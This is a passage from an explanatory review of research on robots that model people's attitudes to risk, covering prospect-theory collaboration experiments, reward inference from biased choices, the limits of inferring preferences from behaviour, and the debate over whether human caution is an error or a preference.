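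Kwon and colleagues treat the robot's shorter path as a sign of greater safety, because the robot had to make detours when it got in its partner's way. Path length is only a rough proxy for danger, since a long detour can be harmless and a short, fast movement can hit someone's hand. The distance between hand and gripper would be a more direct measure. The statistical evidence is also slightly weaker than the paper suggests, because it reports t(9) = 2.24 with p < 0.05, but the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052.

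Seventy-five percent of 20 trials is 15, an odd number, so at least one of the ten participants built a different tower with each robot. According to Stanford AI Lab, the stable tower takes more robot movement, so the choice of tower could explain part of the difference in time and distance. In a group of ten, even one such participant may affect the result.

Participants rated the task as more efficient with the risk-aware robot (p < 0.05), and there was weaker evidence that they preferred working with it (p < 0.07). They also rated it higher for enjoyment, how well it understood people and how accurately it predicted them, but these differences were not significant. One participant complained that the noisily rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

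The experiment shows that a robot can help more when it correctly predicts its partner's choice, but not that it needs prospect theory to make the prediction. A robot programmed to always expect the stable tower would have made the same moves and presumably done just as well, as would one that predicted the most common choice in the online survey.

Kwon and colleagues stress that a risk-aware robot differs from one that is always cautious because it adapts to what people prefer. This is true of the model, but the experiment used only one pair of towers, for which both robots would behave the same way. The researchers could have tested the difference by gradually making the unstable tower safer until most people switched to it. A risk-aware robot should switch at about the same point, while an always-cautious robot would keep helping with the stable tower.

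The baseline robot's planner may also have contributed to the clashes. Suppose a helpful reach saves four seconds and a clash wastes six. If the robot puts the chance that the person will build the stable tower at 49%, it has an expected loss of about a second whichever tower it starts on, so it should wait to see which cup the person reaches for. At 84%, starting on the stable tower saves an average of 2.4 seconds. A noisily rational robot that could wait would have been a stronger baseline, and the risk-aware robot's advantage over it would have been the time saved by starting early.

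### When the robot has the wrong model of risk

A robot that models its partner's attitude to risk can get that attitude wrong. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang studied the consequences in an experiment published in *Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025 (volume 14, issue 2), which they summarise in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). They trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones, then paired people with either the matching policy or the opposite one, which gave four combinations. The analysis used 38 participants, who each played seven games in which they and the robot pursued a target together and could take risks.

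Smith and Zhang trained the policies by reinforcement learning, without data from people. The learning program estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Normally it updates this estimate towards an average over the possible outcomes, but Smith and Zhang weighted the outcomes according to cumulative prospect theory. Each estimate depends on the estimates for later situations, so the distortions carry through the whole task. This avoids the assumption in Kwon and colleagues' longer-task model that people misjudge only the risks of their current move.

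With the wrong policy, teams earned less reward, completed fewer tasks, and played longer games. Participants rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. The mismatched robot also seems to have worked against its partner's preferences, since teams took more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking.

These results don't depend on prospect theory being a correct account of the participants. Smith and Zhang told people there was a high chance of a large penalty to make them risk-averse, or a low chance of a small one to make them risk-seeking. A participant who calculated expected rewards perfectly would also have been more careful after the first message. The researchers excluded eight people who did not behave as intended, which probably made the groups differ more than a robot's ordinary partners would.

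The four combinations also did not include a noisily rational robot, so a designer can't learn from the experiment whether a wrong guess about someone's attitude to risk is worse than ignoring risk altogether. The designer would need to know this when a robot gets a new partner. Smith and Zhang propose that robots should plan for the possibility that their model is wrong and, when things go badly, use the model to explain why.

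In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025), Smith and Zhang developed an agent that doesn't know its partner's attitude to risk in advance and adapts to it during the task. In tests with simulated partners, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, and its behaviour was more predictable and closer to the partner's risk preferences.

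## Inferring goals and preferences from imperfect choices

Kwon and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew the person's rewards, meaning how much they valued each outcome, and used these to predict their actions. Robots often have to infer rewards instead, for example by learning from a passenger's choices how much they mind delay compared with danger. This is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is a person's behaviour in a task.

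### Running the choice model backwards

A choice model gives P(a | r), the probability that a person takes action *a* if their rewards are *r*. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the rewards given the action:

P(r | a) = P(a | r)·P(r) / Σ P(a | r′)·P(r′).

Here P(r) is the probability the robot assigned to rewards r before observing the person's actions, and the sum runs over every set of rewards it considers possible. Only the choice model connects the person's actions to what they want. If that model is misspecified, meaning it differs from how the person chooses, the robot can mistake a quirk in their choices for a difference in what they want.

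The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a published study. A person can accept a 1% chance of a collision or take a detour that loses them 30 points. The robot assigns equal probability to the person losing 1,000 or 4,000 points in a collision, and it uses the noisily rational model with θ = 0.1. If the loss is 1,000, the expected loss from accepting the risk is only 10 points, so the model gives the detour a probability of 12%. If the loss is 4,000, that probability is 73%. When the person takes the detour, the probability the robot assigns to the larger loss rises to 86%.

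Suppose the true penalty is 1,000 and the person weighs probabilities by the 1992 formula for losses, with δ = 0.69 and rewards left undistorted. The 1% chance then has a decision weight of about 4%, so avoiding it is worth about 40 points to them. A robot with this risk-aware model would predict the detour 72% of the time at the lower penalty and almost always at the higher one. After seeing one detour, it would be only 58% confident in the higher penalty. The first time the person accepted the risk, the robot would almost rule out the higher penalty.

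The person takes the detour 72% of the time. The noisily rational robot's model predicts 73% if the collision penalty is 4,000. That value is wrong, but it fits the person's choices closely, so the robot tends to become more confident in it as it observes more of them.

The person would give up at most 39.7 points to avoid the 1% risk of a collision. If the robot could find this limit and assumed that the person maximizes expected reward, it would infer a collision penalty of 39.7 / 0.01, or about 3,970 points, which is four times too high. That estimate would still fit the person's choices at a 1% risk, so the error would show only when the odds changed.

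| Chance of collision | Most the person would pay | What the robot expects them to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 4 |
| 1% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 170 | 397 |
| 50% | 454 | 1,984 |

The robot expects too much caution when the risk is high and too little when it is very low. Real drivers may differ considerably from these figures, because the 1992 formula is unreliable for probabilities this close to zero.

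### Learning rewards and attitudes to risk together

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford but outside Sadigh's lab, worked on this problem before the 2020 paper. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), they studied ten people in a driving simulator who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. They modelled the drivers with coherent risk measures, a family of formulas used in finance. Each formula calculates the expected cost under the worst of a set of possible probability distributions. A larger set describes a more cautious driver, or one who is less sure of the odds.

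With about a minute of driving from each participant, the method could imitate styles from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. It also matched the participants' driving more closely than a risk-neutral model did, especially when there was a serious risk of collision.

One coherent risk measure, conditional value at risk, averages the loss over a chosen fraction of cases, starting from the worst. Someone who considers only the worst quarter of cases would also give up 40 points to avoid the 1% collision risk in the example above, because a collision makes up 4% of that quarter. At a 10% risk they would give up 400, almost exactly what the robot's noisily rational model predicts. The two predictions diverge only when the risk exceeds 25%. At 50%, this person would give up 1,000 points, while the robot's model predicts 1,984. To distinguish dread of an outcome from caution about risk, a designer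 therefore needs to observe choices over a wide range of probabilities.

Other researchers have used prospect theory to infer rewards. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) used the theory's curve for gains and losses to model ride-sharing passengers, with prices and travel times from a real company. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulated two players who had to leave a room without colliding. Its algorithm inferred each player's rewards, probability weighting and depth of reasoning about the other player, and recovered the rewards more accurately than a risk-neutral method. However, the paper's theory requires all rewards to be positive, so it can't represent loss aversion.

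*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in places such as corridors and doorways. The robot could take seven actions, including slowing down and turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of the result, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, and a learning program used their answers to estimate how much the users cared about each feature.

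One type of user maximised expected reward, another had the 1992 median prospect-theory parameters, and a third had stronger distortions, with a loss aversion of 3. Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed users maximised expected reward and another that estimated the feature weights and prospect-theory parameters together. They scored both by regret, the value lost when the learner chooses a different action from the user in a new scene.

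Each learner did best with the users it was designed for. With the two risk-sensitive users, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's remained higher. The simpler learner did better with users who maximised expected reward, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters making it less efficient. They plot regret as curves averaged over five runs and don't state figures, so the study is better evidence of which learner did better than of how large the difference was.

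The risk-sensitive users made their choices with the same formula that the prospect-theory learner was fitting. Real people may not follow that formula, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Those tests would need a new kind of question, because robots usually show people one definite path rather than a range of possible outcomes. Low regret also doesn't prove that a learner found the right feature weights, since different weights can lead to the same choices. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would better test whether the robot had learned what the user wanted.

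The simulation also reveals little about very rare accidents, because with 50 runs per action, the smallest chance of a collision that a user could see was 2%. Tung and colleagues put the 1992 medians into a different weighting function from the one they were estimated for. This function gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of about 8%, compared with about 6% under the original function.

### Other ways to handle imperfect choices

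Stanford's ILIAD Lab has published several methods for learning from imperfect people that don't rely on a theory of risk. *Asking Easy Questions*, from 2019, aims to prevent people's mistakes. In 2022, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues published a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, so that a robot can learn more from the skilled ones. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, from 2024, drops the assumption that people prefer the behaviour that collects more reward. It assumes instead that they prefer the one that comes closer to the best available.

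These methods might not correct for a consistent attitude toward risk. Someone may find it easy to choose between the two towers and still choose cautiously every time. A robot that estimates expertise could mistake this caution for a lack of skill.

Another option is to give less weight to choices that are probably biased. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues proposed this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* for language models that learn from people's comparisons of answers. A separate language model estimates the probability that the person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method lowers the rationality coefficient for that comparison as this probability rises. Because the estimate depends on the chosen answer and not just the question, the method can still learn from people who avoid a common mistake.

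Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to elicit biases, usually with three biased preferences for every unbiased one. Models trained with their method were less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained in the standard way. But the researchers constructed the biased preferences themselves, and they could treat one answer to each question as correct. A robot has no comparable correct answer for how much a person should give up to avoid a collision.

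Lowering the coefficient also discards information. In the collision example, a robot that set θ close to zero would remain undecided between the two costs after seeing the detour. This is better than being confidently wrong, but the robot would learn almost nothing.

A robot that correctly models a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward they prefer, so the robot can't infer their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which shows the robot their preference.

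### Can behaviour separate wants from biases?

Every method above assumes something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such assumptions are unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. A person who takes the detour may want to avoid collisions, may be indifferent to them and take detours out of habit, or may even want a collision but consistently choose actions that prevent it.

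More observation can't settle the matter, because the proof assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and rewards. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it only has to record the behaviour. A person who wants collisions and fails is about as simple to describe as one who successfully avoids them, because the program only has to reverse the rewards and the planner. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. It is hard to define what counts as reasonable, but it is also difficult to see a natural choice that would avoid the problem.

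Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in practice in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to learn the planners of 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, some of them short-sighted or wrong about probabilities, in mazes containing rewards and penalties. They measured how much reward a robot would earn by acting on what it had inferred. When the network was initially trained to imitate a perfect planner, the robot earned 86% of the maximum on average, compared with 80% when it assumed noisy rationality. Without that initial training, it earned less than 3%.

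Yet the network that failed to infer rewards predicted actions better. With perfect demonstrators, it predicted 72% of moves correctly in mazes with the same rewards but different walls, while the network that started from a perfect planner predicted 64%. A robot can therefore predict people well and still be wrong about what they want. The accuracy tests in the 2020 paper can't show whether the risk-aware model would infer rewards well.

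Learning the planner from scratch also reduced performance. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planning formula earned 98%, about ten percentage points more than the neural networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots need a compromise between learning everything from data and using known human biases. A formula such as prospect theory, with parameters fitted to the person, is one such compromise.

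Shah and colleagues' results also show that a wrong model of risk isn't always harmful. The exact formula, which assumed nearly perfect choices, still earned about 98% with demonstrators who consistently misjudged probabilities, but only 9% with unbiased demonstrators who sometimes chose at random. They suggest that in these mazes the robot mostly needed to find the best location, which a biased person usually reaches anyway. In the collision example, the same bias matters much more because the robot has to know how much worse one outcome is than another.

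Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less discouraging for a designer who is willing to assume a particular form of bias. Someone who would give up at most 40 points to avoid a 1% risk of collision and at most 170 to avoid a 10% risk can't be maximising expected reward with a single collision penalty. Choices at several odds can therefore distinguish between the candidate models, although they can't prove that any of them is right.

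*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve as they learn a task. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best action eventually disappears, it can learn which action is best but can't reliably learn how much better it is. If the person is noisily rational and their estimates of the rewards become accurate, the observer can also learn how much better the best action is, provided it knows θ and the overall scale of the rewards. The noise helps because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

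### Is caution a mistake or a preference?

A robot that correctly infers a person's rewards and attitude to risk still has to decide whether to adopt that attitude when acting on their behalf. In the collision example, the person overweights a 10% risk and would give up 170 points to avoid it. If the overweighting is a mistake, the robot should use the true odds and give up no more than 100. If it reflects how the person wants to treat risk, the robot should be willing to give up 170. The robot that models the person as noisily rational would give up as many as 397, which is too much in either case.

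The preference for the stable tower in the cup task may not be a mistake. Suppose people judge probabilities perfectly, but each extra point matters slightly less to them than the last, so that x points have a utility of x^α, with α below 1. They should choose the stable tower whenever 20^α is greater than 0.2 × 105^α, which is true for any α below ln 5 / ln 5.25, or about 0.97. A slightly curved utility function is therefore enough to explain the preference within ordinary expected utility theory. A robot that steered such a person towards the unstable tower would make them worse off.

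On the other hand, Kwon and colleagues encouraged the laboratory participants to maximise their total points. Someone who fully adopted that goal would value every point equally, so choosing the stable tower would be an error. But participants could reasonably have understood the instruction to mean aiming for a high score, which isn't the same as maximising the average score. Over the 12 towers each participant built, always choosing the unstable one would have a 56% chance of producing a lower total than always choosing the stable one. The unstable tower's average advantage of one point per attempt is very small compared with the effect of luck.

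Economists also argue against explaining caution over small stakes by the diminishing value of money. As Singh and colleagues note, a person whose utility curve made them even slightly cautious about moderate sums would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones. The argument applies less clearly to people who judge the points in a game separately from everything else they have, but judging outcomes this way is itself a feature of prospect theory.

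Prospect theory does not settle whether these patterns are mistakes. In a reply on the blog Data Colada, Oprea notes that the theory has always been descriptive and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to find out by removing the risk. In one task, participants valued 100 boxes, of which 90 held $25 and 10 were empty. In the risky version, they would receive the contents of one random box. In the riskless version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, $22.50.

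The second version involves no risk, so attitudes to risk can't explain valuing it at anything other than $22.50. But participants made the same pattern of errors in both versions, as if they were distorting probabilities even when there were none, and people who made larger errors in one tended to make larger errors in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because the options are hard to evaluate. If so, a robot should usually correct for the distortion when it acts on someone's behalf.

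Critics argue that many participants misunderstood the riskless version. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, a 2025 working paper by Banki and colleagues, reports that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the riskless boxes correctly but still treated the risky ones as prospect theory predicts. Oprea replied that this comparison relies too much on the median, and that the smaller group's full range of answers still leans towards the errors prospect theory predicts.

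A larger study supports the critics on the main point. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and checked whether they understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk. People who understood this were still very cautious over small stakes in the risky tasks, but much less so in the riskless ones. These results suggest that a robot should not treat caution as an error by default. They don't prove that the remaining caution is a considered preference, because the researchers also found that tests of understanding miss many poor choices.

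That study focused on small-stakes caution and a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, so it offers less guidance about rare and serious accidents. For a car or a robot arm, a designer could explain the odds in several ways and see whether people change their minds. If someone still wants the detour after being told that 99 out of 100 such trips end safely, the robot has a better reason to respect that choice than if it had only watched them drive.
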